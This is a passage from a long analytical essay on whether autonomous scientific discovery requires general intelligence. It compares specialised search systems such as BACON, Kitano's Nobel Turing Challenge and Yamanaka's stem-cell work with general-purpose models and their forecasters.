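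The argument also wrongly implies that chess requires general intelligence. Evolution did not select for chess either, and people play it with the same brain they use for astrophysics, yet Deep Blue won without any general capacity. MIRI can reply that chess, like Go, has a small and completely known world. That reply is sound, but it relies on the point about directing attention, so the history of the human brain adds little to the case.

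It is also unclear whether general intelligence is a single capacity. Deutsch reasons in "Creative Blocks" that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the small genetic difference between them. He therefore thinks that a single idea may be all that AI researchers lack. A contributor to *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet* pointed out that if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees already have three, a small change could supply the fourth, but the fourth would be useless alone. Human generality might therefore come from fairly specialised parts that work well together, which would support the hope of building a discoverer out of specialised programs.

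### Experience and reasoning about reasoning

Scientific American describes two studies of AI models that predicted well without learning the underlying principles. One model could predict a planet's orbit around a star but could not reproduce the physical laws involved. Another learned to navigate New York City but could not produce an accurate street map. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks such failures show that lived experience matters when researchers work out basic principles. He expects AI systems to have difficulty asking fresh questions because they know the world only through the data that people give them. He supports using AI to speed up science but regards talk of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists as hype.

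To reach the necessity claim from here, one would have to argue that scientists notice surprising results because they have expectations about how the world works, that they form these expectations by living in it, and that no narrow range of experience would be enough. Kambhampati does not argue the last point, which is doubtful. Direct experience can be extensive but narrow, as it would be for a robot that had run one kind of chemical reaction for ten years. Physicists also know electrons only through instruments, and engineers can connect a machine to the same instruments. The orbit study may have a simpler explanation. Training a model only to predict positions does not specifically reward finding the laws, and Battleday and Gershman would expect a system that solves such an easy problem not to find them.

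Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, shares some of Kambhampati's doubts. He says that a language model "doesn't even know what it's doing is science". Yet he also thinks it almost certain that AI systems will become good enough to win Nobel prizes, and is unsure only whether this will take 10 years or 50. An objection to current models therefore implies little about what a system must be like to make discoveries.

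Yolanda Gil's objection concerns meta-reasoning, the ability to evaluate and adjust one's own reasoning. She told Scientific American that it could help AI systems judge which types of experiment will produce the best results and revise their theories when new findings come in. An autonomous discoverer surely needs some form of meta-reasoning, since without it a machine could not tell that it was working on the wrong problem. But a narrow system can have it to some degree. Deep Blue's search extensions selected lines of play to search more deeply, and a chemistry program could record which of its predictions fail and choose its experiments differently. Gil calls for tools with a wider range of capabilities, but that doesn't mean each tool must be able to do everything, and a separate program might monitor the rest.

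Defenders of the necessity claim should perhaps base their case on such a monitor. When an immunology experiment gives a strange result, the cause might be a new kind of immune response, but it might also be a contaminated reagent, a mislabelled tube, a mistake in the analysis software or fabricated data in an earlier paper. The monitor would have to consider all of these, and nobody can list every possible cause in advance. Bar-Hillel's translator faced much the same problem, since any fact about the world might matter for translating some sentence.

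A translator has to deal with every sentence in a text, but a discovery system can abandon results it cannot explain and carry on. It would miss some discoveries, possibly including the best ones, because a strange result is sometimes the first sign of something important. Still, a single discovery by a system without general intelligence would refute the strongest version of the necessity claim, and one made without wasting too many experiments would count heavily against the practical version.

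## The case that specialised systems are enough

### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon argued in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) that scientific discovery needs no theory of its own. In his view, scientists use the same kinds of mental process as chess players choosing a move or doctors making a diagnosis. They use heuristic search, which means exploring possibilities with rules of thumb instead of going through all of them. He thought that insight was only recognition, and that people could drop words such as "genius" or define them in equally ordinary terms.

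BACON, a program that Simon developed with Pat Langley and others, is an example of such a search. Its users gave it each planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, and the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, *P*. The program looked for a combination of the two whose value was the same for every planet. It divided one quantity by another when the two rose together, and multiplied them when one rose as the other fell. The figures below are relative to Earth's.

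| | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1 | 1.52 | 5.20 |
| *P* | 1 | 1.88 | 11.86 |
| *D*/*P* | 1 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| *D*²/*P* | 1 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| *D*³/*P*² | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. That term rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law of planetary motion states.

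In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon reports that four of fourteen college students found the same law when researchers gave them the figures without saying what the figures measured. Finding the law from the figures therefore requires no knowledge of astronomy. But someone had already chosen the right two columns, much as people prepared the table for AI Feynman, and Simon admitted that programs that discovered something new were "all too rare".

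Simon answered that scientists also search for problems, and often find one while working on another. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. According to economic theory, the next dollar should do as much good in one use as in the other. Nobody was making the decision that way, and he could not see how anyone could. This led him to ask how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice. The problem occupied him for the next 52 years, and his work on it won him the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics.

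Simon and Deepak Kulkarni wrote KEKADA, a program that similarly searches for an explanation when it gets an unexpected result. It simulates the research of Hans Krebs, who worked out how the body makes urea. Simon conceded that they had not worked out what KEKADA would need to repeat his own discovery. In *Machine discovery* (1995), he still described the search for new concepts and new ways of representing problems as a relatively new research subject.

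If Simon is right, a discoverer needs no special faculty but may still need broad knowledge. Simon wrote, "No surprise without expectations, and no expectations without knowledge." The officials' behaviour in Milwaukee surprised him because it conflicted with economics, and he thought it would have seemed natural without his training in the subject. A program that knew only about city government would probably have missed the problem.

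### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), which sets a 2050 deadline, also treats discovery as search, but on a far larger scale. The Nobel prize symbolises the level of discovery Kitano has in mind, and he wants a continuous flow of discoveries rather than a single one.

The goal is a machine that can do highly autonomous research and make discoveries at scale. It must also choose its topics strategically and communicate its results, including the reasoning behind them, their value and their implications for society.

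Kitano expects an AI scientist to be a "constellation of software and hardware modules" that interact. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) likewise describes a federation of modules, with separate modules for tasks such as reading the literature, generating hypotheses, running simulations, planning experiments, controlling laboratory robots and looking for errors in the results.

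Human scientists usually pursue the hypotheses that seem most likely to lead to something important. Kitano would have the machine generate and test as many as possible without first judging their importance. He argued in a 2016 article that people have to choose the right question because their time is limited, but a machine that investigates every question is bound to include the right one. The article appears in English in *Proposals from Visionary Council*, by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues.

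Hypotheses often depend on one another, so Kitano arranges them in a tree. Suppose either *h*2 alone, or *h*3 and *h*4 together, would explain a biological process. Each of these rests on hypotheses about molecules: *h*2 on *h*5 and *h*6, *h*3 on *h*6 and *h*7, and *h*4 on *h*8. The machine begins with the hypotheses about molecules. If *h*5 fails, *h*3 and *h*4 could still explain the process, but if *h*6 fails, neither explanation holds. In the full scheme, each point in the tree is a set of related hypotheses that robots test together.

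Kitano's main argument for such thoroughness is what he calls the horizon problem. An important discovery may depend on earlier findings that looked trivial when someone made them. A scientist who always follows the most promising lead may never reach it, whereas a machine that tests everything will. The gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 won two of its developers the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It goes back to unexplained repeats that researchers noticed in bacterial DNA in 1987, which few people looking for a prize would have chosen to study.

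The obvious difficulty is the number of experiments. At a 2024 meeting, King described a robot scientist called Genesis (programme in *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*, Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology). Genesis studies yeast, and its designers intend it to run 1,000 cycles of experiment a day. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which make about 18 million pairs and 36 billion groups of three. At one test per cycle, Genesis would need about 50 years to test all the pairs and about 100,000 years to test all the groups of three.

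Kitano accepts that science is harder to search than chess or Go, and that even his machine would have limited resources. He would start with hypotheses of one form, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes, and he considers how to sample the possibilities one of the most important research questions. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why sampling matters so much in biomedicine. Programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have done well in mathematics, where checking each one takes almost no time or money, but a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

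A machine that cannot test every hypothesis must judge which ones to test, and exhaustive search was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. Whether autonomous scientific discovery requires general intelligence in practice therefore depends partly on whether knowledge of a single field is enough to choose hypotheses well.

### Yamanaka's stem cells

Specialised methods may have been nearly enough for one prize-winning discovery. Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for turning ordinary body cells back into stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. Kitano describes this work as a search, partly in databases, followed by optimisation through experiments.

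Yamanaka and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi began with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells. Trying every combination would have taken more than 16 million experiments. Instead, they put all 24 into mouse cells at once, and some of the cells came to resemble stem cells. They then left out one gene at a time and identified ten that seemed to matter. Doing the same with those ten narrowed the set to four. The two rounds required 34 combinations.

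A specialised program could plausibly have carried out this part of the work. Kitano thinks an AI scientist could handle an instruction to find a way to turn one given type of cell into another, though he calls this difficult. He thinks "cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first. A robotic system has already done something comparable. It searched among 200 million possible combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later trials, and found good conditions for growing retinal cells from reprogrammed stem cells.

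Before the search, Yamanaka had to think that an ordinary cell could become a stem cell again, and guess that the genes which maintain stem cells might also create them. If the guess had been wrong, no search among the 24 genes would have succeeded. But both ideas came from within cell biology. John Gurdon, who shared the prize, had shown decades earlier that the nucleus of a frog's intestinal cell could direct the growth of a whole animal. Unlike Simon in Milwaukee, Yamanaka did not need another discipline to see the problem, so his discovery is better evidence that a specialised system might be enough.

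Kitano's other example is the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of chemicals, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa, Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger later developed this into conductive plastics and won the 2000 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Kitano treats the accident as a random step outside the usual range of conditions, which a machine could take deliberately. That explains how a machine could produce the film, but Shirakawa also noticed that the film was interesting. A machine that measured only how much of the usual product it had made might have recorded a failure and gone on to the next experiment.

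### Does the Challenge require general intelligence?

Kitano did not claim in his 2021 proposal that scientific discovery requires general intelligence. In his 2016 article, he described an AI that would be "super-human in a specific and limited area", meaning scientific discovery, with an initial focus on the life sciences. In a related proposal to the Japanese government, he argued that a single system with access to all information would not make a major discovery. He preferred many systems with different knowledge and research histories, because they would pursue different questions.

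Some evidence supports that preference. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading language models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models converged on similar ideas. Specialised systems with different training might explore more widely, though the experiment did not test any.

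The second part of Kitano's goal does seem to require general abilities. To choose topics strategically, a machine might have to compare the value of quite different lines of research, and to explain the social implications of a discovery, it would need to know a good deal about society. Kitano also says that discoveries like CRISPR require an AI scientist to connect distant fields. He suggests that copies of the system could each specialise in one area and share what they find. Together, the copies might have general intelligence even if none of them had it alone.

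However, a machine could refute the necessity claim without meeting all of the second goal. It would have to find its own question within its field and interpret the answer, but it could leave the social implications to someone else.

The organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge treat the matter as unsettled. The agenda for their October 2023 workshop, published by the Swedish AI research programme WASP (2024), includes the question "To succeed in the Nobel Turing Challenge do we need AGI?" Participants in a session on prize-level research were to consider whether such work is different in kind from normal science, as Kuhn thought, or whether the situation is "more like in chess". After the workshop, King, Kitano and colleagues said in *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science* that they believed achievements worthy of a Nobel prize could be "fully automated" by 2050. They did not mention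 general intelligence.

King gives a reason to think that specialised systems might be enough. AI programs have traditionally struggled to tell which facts about the world are relevant to a problem, but scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a system working on one mainly needs to understand the scientific context and can ignore unrelated subjects such as vegetables and politics. He adds that nature, unlike a business rival, does not try to deceive anyone.

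This partly answers the argument that an immunology machine would need general intelligence to trace the cause of a strange result. King recommends experiments that locate the fault. One is a positive control, a test that should produce a known response. If the control fails, the machine can discard the batch without knowing whether the cause was a contaminated reagent or a mislabelled tube. It can also repeat the work on different equipment. These checks will not catch everything, but they greatly reduce the need for a complete list of possible causes.

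### Bounded services and a scientist without goals

Two proposals from AI safety research would also limit an artificial scientist, but their purpose is to guard against powerful AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the earlier version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. Developers would build many services instead of one all-purpose agent. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. In research, one service might propose designs for a drug, another might simulate them and a third might look for flaws. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually take on almost any task.

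A service with a limited job may still need broad knowledge, as in Drexler's example of translation, which may require a system to know a great deal about the world. The collection of services as a whole is not specialised either, and his subtitle describes it "as General Intelligence". Even if adding a service for each new field amounts to rebuilding the system, the system would do the rebuilding itself. A discovery by the full collection would therefore not refute the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence, but a discovery by a few services that knew only immunology would, if they also chose the question.

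In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data and estimate how probable each one is. The other would use those theories to answer questions. Suppose the system gives one theory of Parkinson's disease a probability of 0.7 and its only rival 0.3. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the system would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, rather than relying on the likelier theory alone and answering 90%.

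This system is also limited in its goals rather than its knowledge. Bengio and his colleagues want it to understand the world broadly and to remain useful as AI surpasses human abilities. It would not make discoveries autonomously either, since people would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Connecting it to a laboratory and letting it choose its own research would make it the kind of agent Bengio and his colleagues hope to avoid.

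Both proposals count against the idea that a useful artificial scientist must be an agent with wide-ranging goals. But they don't show that an artificial scientist could manage with narrow knowledge, so they don't refute the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence.

### The people who build the modules

Someone has to design and connect the modules of an AI scientist, and a defender of the necessity claim can say that this work requires general intelligence. Bisht and colleagues point out that in several well-known cases of discovery with AI, people specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. They think this results from how developers design the systems and that greater scale will not fix it. For example, MatterGen can propose materials with the properties its users request, but it does not work out which property is limiting battery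 research. Bisht and colleagues are criticising agents built on language models, but their point applies at least as well to specialised systems.

Kitano allows human experts to serve as modules, which makes the objection harder to answer. If an expert supplied the decisive idea, the discovery would not be autonomous.

But designing a machine is different from helping it make a discovery. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue had general intelligence, and nobody concludes from this that chess requires it.

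To tell the difference, King suggests that researchers record who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, dealt with failures and interpreted the result, and that they weigh each contribution by its importance. Replacing a bottle of reagent, for example, matters much less than providing the central idea. He also wants them to write down the question, the system's setup and the human contributions before anyone knows the result.

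Designers can still unintentionally supply part of the answer, as BACON's did when they gave it the right two columns of data. A good check would be whether the same system could then make a second discovery in its field that its designers had not anticipated, without further work from them.

King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments to answer a question people have set. At level 4, people set only a broad field and high-level goals, and the system finds its own questions within them. At level 5, a system identifies important problems and creates new concepts without human direction. A specialised discoverer would therefore need to reach level 4, but not level 5.

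### King's forecast

In 2025, King told Scientific American that a prize-winning machine might take 10 years or 50; the longer estimate would miss the Challenge's 2050 deadline. In August 2026, he wrote that progress towards the 2050 goal was "ahead of schedule", but that no existing system matched a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy. People still usually chose the field, and the systems rarely invented new experimental techniques or decided which problems were important.

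According to OIST, he estimated at the 2024 workshop that there were about a hundred robot scientists in the world. Most had been built to optimise a product rather than improve a theory, and most had not been conclusively shown to be faster or cheaper than human researchers. The lack of conclusive evidence on speed and cost matters for the practical version of the necessity claim.

General-purpose models are also a major reason for King's optimism in 2026. He says that these models, along with autonomous agents and laboratory robots, make it possible to build AI scientists "far more general" than his early robots, Adam and Eve. His forecast could therefore come true even if specialised systems made none of the discoveries.

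## The case that general-purpose models will get there first

Even if Simon and Kitano are right that discovery is a kind of search that a specialised system could do, a general-purpose model may still do it first. On this view it doesn't much matter whether general intelligence is necessary, because general-purpose models are the easiest way to build a machine that makes discoveries. Dario Amodei (chief executive of Anthropic), Sam Rodriques (head of the research lab FutureHouse) and OpenAI all expect large discoveries from such models, and all have predicted when they will come.

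### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, and in that case the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in little more than the length of a typical project. Methods that can use it then overtake those built on human knowledge.

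Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls their dismay when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. Deep Blue fits the lesson imperfectly, since its builders also credited a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, fits much better. Sutton's other examples include Go, speech recognition and computer vision, as Matuschak notes in *Rich Sutton*.

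Applied to science, the lesson counts against programs such as BACON, whose designers wrote the rules of thumb by hand. It may also count against designs that divide research into modules the way human scientists do. But it does not directly favour general-purpose models, because Sutton was writing about general *methods*. Deep Blue and AlphaZero used general methods but could play only board games. AlphaFold is a neural network that learned from data, as Sutton would recommend, but predicts only the structures of molecules.

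The bitter lesson favors general-purpose models only if the best use of more computation is to train one model on nearly everything. That proved true of language, where such models overtook systems built only to translate, but it is less obviously true of a science in which the useful data are measurements of one kind. AlphaZero could also produce its own data by playing millions of games against itself, while an immunologist has to wait for cells to grow, however much computation is available.

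### Shared skills and shared costs

Projects in immunology and geology both involve reading papers, writing software to analyse data, planning experiments and explaining the results. The builders of a specialised system have to supply each of these skills or leave them to people, while a general-purpose model already has them to some degree and can use them across fields.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do, including inventing methods and directing experiments. He said people most often misunderstood him to mean a tool for analysing data. The system would probably resemble today's language models and could run as millions of copies, some perhaps trained further for particular tasks.

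Amodei's reading of the history of biology is one reason to want breadth. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also could have been made earlier. Scientists took about 25 years to realise that they could use CRISPR, a bacterial system, to edit genes. Kitano treats CRISPR as a reason to test every hypothesis, but Amodei concludes that science has too few people who can see such connections. If he is right, a system trained on many fields has an advantage that a faster search within one field would not provide, although the skill he describes might still be skill in biology rather than general intelligence.

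A physics calculation from 2026 shows how far shared skills can go. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old subfield, set in a simplified theory of particles that physicists use to develop their methods. The answer to such a problem is a sum of corrections called loops, and each further loop takes much more work. According to von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), published on Anthropic's website, Anthropic's model Claude met the challenge within a month by computing a nine-loop result. Claude is a general-purpose model, not a program for particle theory. But von Hippel had chosen a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle, so the result is evidence of technical skill and little evidence of an ability to choose questions.

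One argument for general-purpose models is cost. Suppose a general-purpose model costs *G* to build and *a* to adapt to each field, while a specialised system costs *s* per field. For *n* fields, the general route is cheaper when *G* + *na* < *ns*, or *n* > *G*/(*s* − *a*). With invented figures of $4 billion for *G*, $10 million for *a* and $50 million for *s*, it becomes cheaper after 100 fields. In practice a laboratory does not have to pay *G*, because companies have already built the models for customers who wanted help with code and office work. The laboratory pays only to adapt and run the model, so the general route can be cheaper even for one field.

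Running costs have also fallen quickly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost $25 a year later and about 63 cents after two years.

But a general-purpose model that writes good software also makes specialised systems cheaper to build. If *s* falls towards *a*, general-purpose models lose their cost advantage. Laboratories might well then use them to build narrow models, which would make it unclear which of the two had made a discovery.

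### The forecasts and how they stand

Amodei wrote in 2024 that what he calls powerful AI, smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, could arrive "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said it might be one to two years away. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the trend linking more computing power to better models continued for "only a year or two longer". His earliest date has moved from 2026 to about the middle of 2027. This doesn't make the first forecast false, because he gave 2026 only as a possibility, but that also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

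In August 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, quotes his remedy for public distrust: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

Three months later, in a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Medical experts replied that long clinical trials rule out complete cures within ten years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Amodei himself had written in a 2024 essay that experiments on people often take years and that a cancer cure may require a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can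 shorten. These delays would slow a specialised system just as much, so they weaken his timeline without weakening his case for general-purpose models.

Rodriques made the most specific forecast. He told Scientific American in October 2025 that AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize "by 2030 at the latest", most probably in materials science or in treating diseases such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's. He expects three waves. In the first, AI helps with tasks that scientists assign. In the second, it develops and evaluates hypotheses by searching the literature and analysing data. James Zou of Stanford University had begun work on this second wave with a system built on language models. Given a paper on COVID-19 and its data, the system found that certain immune cells were more likely to swell up as they died, which the original researchers had not explored. In the third wave, AI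 generates its own research questions and runs its own experiments. Rodriques's deadline is still some years off, but Zou's system is some distance from the third wave because people gave it the paper and data it started from.

OpenAI was more cautious. In November 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028. The Decoder reports that Kevin Weil, who leads the company's science team, hoped AI would change science in 2026 as much as it had changed software engineering in 2025. He said this after OpenAI executives had deleted posts wrongly claiming that GPT-5 had solved open mathematical problems. OpenAI's forecast proved far too modest in mathematics, where AI had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by September 2026.

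In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to build an automated researcher that studies AI itself, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Only this second system would come close to autonomous discovery, and OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision.

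*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff know more about the models, but they also have a financial and personal stake in the answer.

### A prediction about order

These forecasts concern which kind of machine will succeed first, not what discovery requires. Someone who thinks narrow AI scientists are possible but that nobody will pay for them could accept the forecasts and still deny that discovery requires general intelligence. Conversely, Deutsch holds that discovery does require general intelligence, but he could consistently expect today's kind of general-purpose model never to make a fundamental discovery, because he does not think broad training amounts to general intelligence.

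A general-purpose model's success is only weak evidence for the necessity claim if such a model would probably have come first anyway. Suppose someone gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and, for the sake of argument, counts the successful model as generally intelligent. If the claim is true, the first machine to make the discovery had to be general. If it is false, but general-purpose models receive most of the money and talent, there might still be a 90% chance that one of them would come first. Seeing this happen should then raise the person's confidence in the claim to only about 53%. If general-purpose and specialized systems had been equally well funded, and equally likely to come first if the claim were false, the person's confidence should rise to 67%.

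The better the argument from cost explains why general-purpose models would achieve autonomous scientific discovery first, the weaker the evidence their success would provide that general intelligence is necessary.

### The chasm between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that rapid progress on tests will carry over to research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

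The way companies train models helps explain this gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for code, which a computer can run, and for mathematics with known answers. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Battleday and Gershman draw a similar distinction between searching for the best answer and setting up the problem.

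Other evidence from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked some of them to design new tests of AI. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for real work inside Google. Not all of that difference comes from open-endedness, because real work can be messy and still have a checkable result.

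OpenAI's figures suggest a similar division of labour. By August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

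If the chasm persists, general-purpose models may contribute to many important discoveries without making one autonomously. That would count against the forecast dates and the idea that current training methods are enough. It would count less against the prediction that general-purpose models will get there first, because specialised systems depend at least as heavily on somebody defining success in advance.

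Those who expect general-purpose models to succeed can reply that the chasm applies to current models. Narayanan grants that the agents could soon overcome their limits in creativity and judgement. They can also cite AI research, which is partly open-ended and seems to be speeding up. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This second point is weaker than it looks, because a company can speed up by having machines do the checkable work while its researchers still make the judgements.

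A better reply is that a discoverer need not be reliable. If each project had a 1% chance of an important result, independently of the others, a company that ran 300 projects would have about a 95% chance of at least one. General-purpose models are well suited to this, since a company can run many copies at once. Someone or something must still pick out any success from the failures. Checking is inexpensive for a proof of a known conjecture, but for a Parkinson's drug the final check is a clinical trial, and nobody could afford 300 of those.

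## How discovery differs from the earlier tasks

Checking who won a chess game is quick and cheap, but testing a possible Parkinson's drug in a clinical trial may take years. Kitano's 2021 proposal lists three ways science differs from games: evaluation is slow and expensive, the hypothesis space (the set of possible explanations or answers that a search can consider) is open-ended, and scientific descriptions are inexact and often wrong. He expects technology to make all three manageable. Two other differences matter at least as much. In science, somebody has to choose the problem, and scientists never write down much of what they know.

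Each difference might mean that discovery needs general intelligence, or only that it needs more data, better instruments or cheaper tests. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for a solid battery electrolyte, which carries ions between the battery's two electrodes. Lithium-ion batteries usually contain a flammable liquid electrolyte, and a solid one might make them safer and let them store more energy. Researchers do not fully understand how ions move through such solids, and no single quantity that a computer can easily calculate covers everything a good electrolyte has to do.

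### The space of possible answers

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and board coordinates describe each one completely. Kitano calls the hypothesis space of science infinite or undefinable. Many quantities in science vary continuously, and an explanation at one level, such as cells, depends on explanations at another, such as molecules.

Size alone is not the obstacle, since no program can go through 10¹⁷⁰ positions either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed an enormous number of combinations as one of three marks of a problem that suits AI, along with a clear objective and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he sees DeepMind's work in both games and science as making a search "tractable".

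Translation has a larger search space than Go. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁷² different strings of 43 words, and sentences have no maximum length. Translation programs handled this by building every sentence from a known vocabulary and learning which sequences were likely. A specialised program can treat electrolytes in much the same way, describing each candidate by its elements, their proportions and the steps for making it. But if ions move through the best material by a mechanism that nobody has described, the program might find the material without being able to explain how it works. Explaining it might require a new concept, and forming one is harder than searching a large space.

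The space is also more open for some problems than for others. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes tests of a Google system (not the Coscientist that Gomes built) on three biomedical tasks. The paper rates the unknown elements as "constrained" for finding new uses for existing drugs, "large" for finding new targets for treatment, and "vast and dynamic" for explaining how a form of gene transfer evolved. A specialised system has the best chance with constrained tasks like the first.

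Kitano draws a similar lesson from Go. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and explored positions near them, while its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and became stronger. A machine could generate hypotheses close to existing knowledge, as AlphaGo did with moves. It could not easily start from random hypotheses, as AlphaGo Zero did with moves, because no one can define the full set of possible hypotheses to sample from.

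### Inexact and mistaken descriptions

A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, while a program that reads scientific papers will encounter errors, gaps and some fabricated results. In electrolyte research, a published conductivity may reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. The usual electrical measurement also combines the resistance inside the material's grains, at the boundaries between them and at the contacts with the electrodes, and separating the three takes expertise.

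Kitano's remedy is to have the machine keep several versions of what is known. Suppose two laboratories report different conductivities for the same material. The machine would keep a separate version for each result and work out the consequences of both. If it turned out that the laboratories had heated their samples differently, the machine could merge the versions, with each result true under its own conditions. If one measurement proved faulty, it could drop the version based on that measurement. This takes a lot of bookkeeping and many repeated tests, but a system with knowledge only of batteries could do it.

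Translation and vision also lacked exact descriptions. Nobody could write down rules for choosing the right sense of "pen" in every sentence or for recognising a cat in every photograph. Karpathy explained in November 2025 that people can instead specify an objective, such as accuracy at classifying images, and let training find a program they could never have written by hand. The training data contained mistakes, but the networks had enough examples to learn the general pattern anyway.

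That solution works less well when a whole field shares the same mistake. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile for several years. The pattern came from a crystal whose structure is ordered but does not repeat, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it conflicted with the training data. They may be right, but Shechtman's critics had general intelligence and rejected it too. A narrow machine built to give repeated measurements more weight than textbooks might at least have kept the anomaly.

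General-purpose models do not reliably respond to contrary evidence either. Bisht and colleagues cite an April 2026 study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26% of cases. Broad knowledge is evidently not enough to make a system change its conclusions when the evidence contradicts them.

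### The cost of checking an answer

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof or reports the error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation for an electrolyte takes hours and only indirectly indicates whether the material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and researchers must then interpret the result. Running continuously for a year, one machine could perform about three million ten-second proof checks, 1,750 five-hour calculations or four three-month syntheses.

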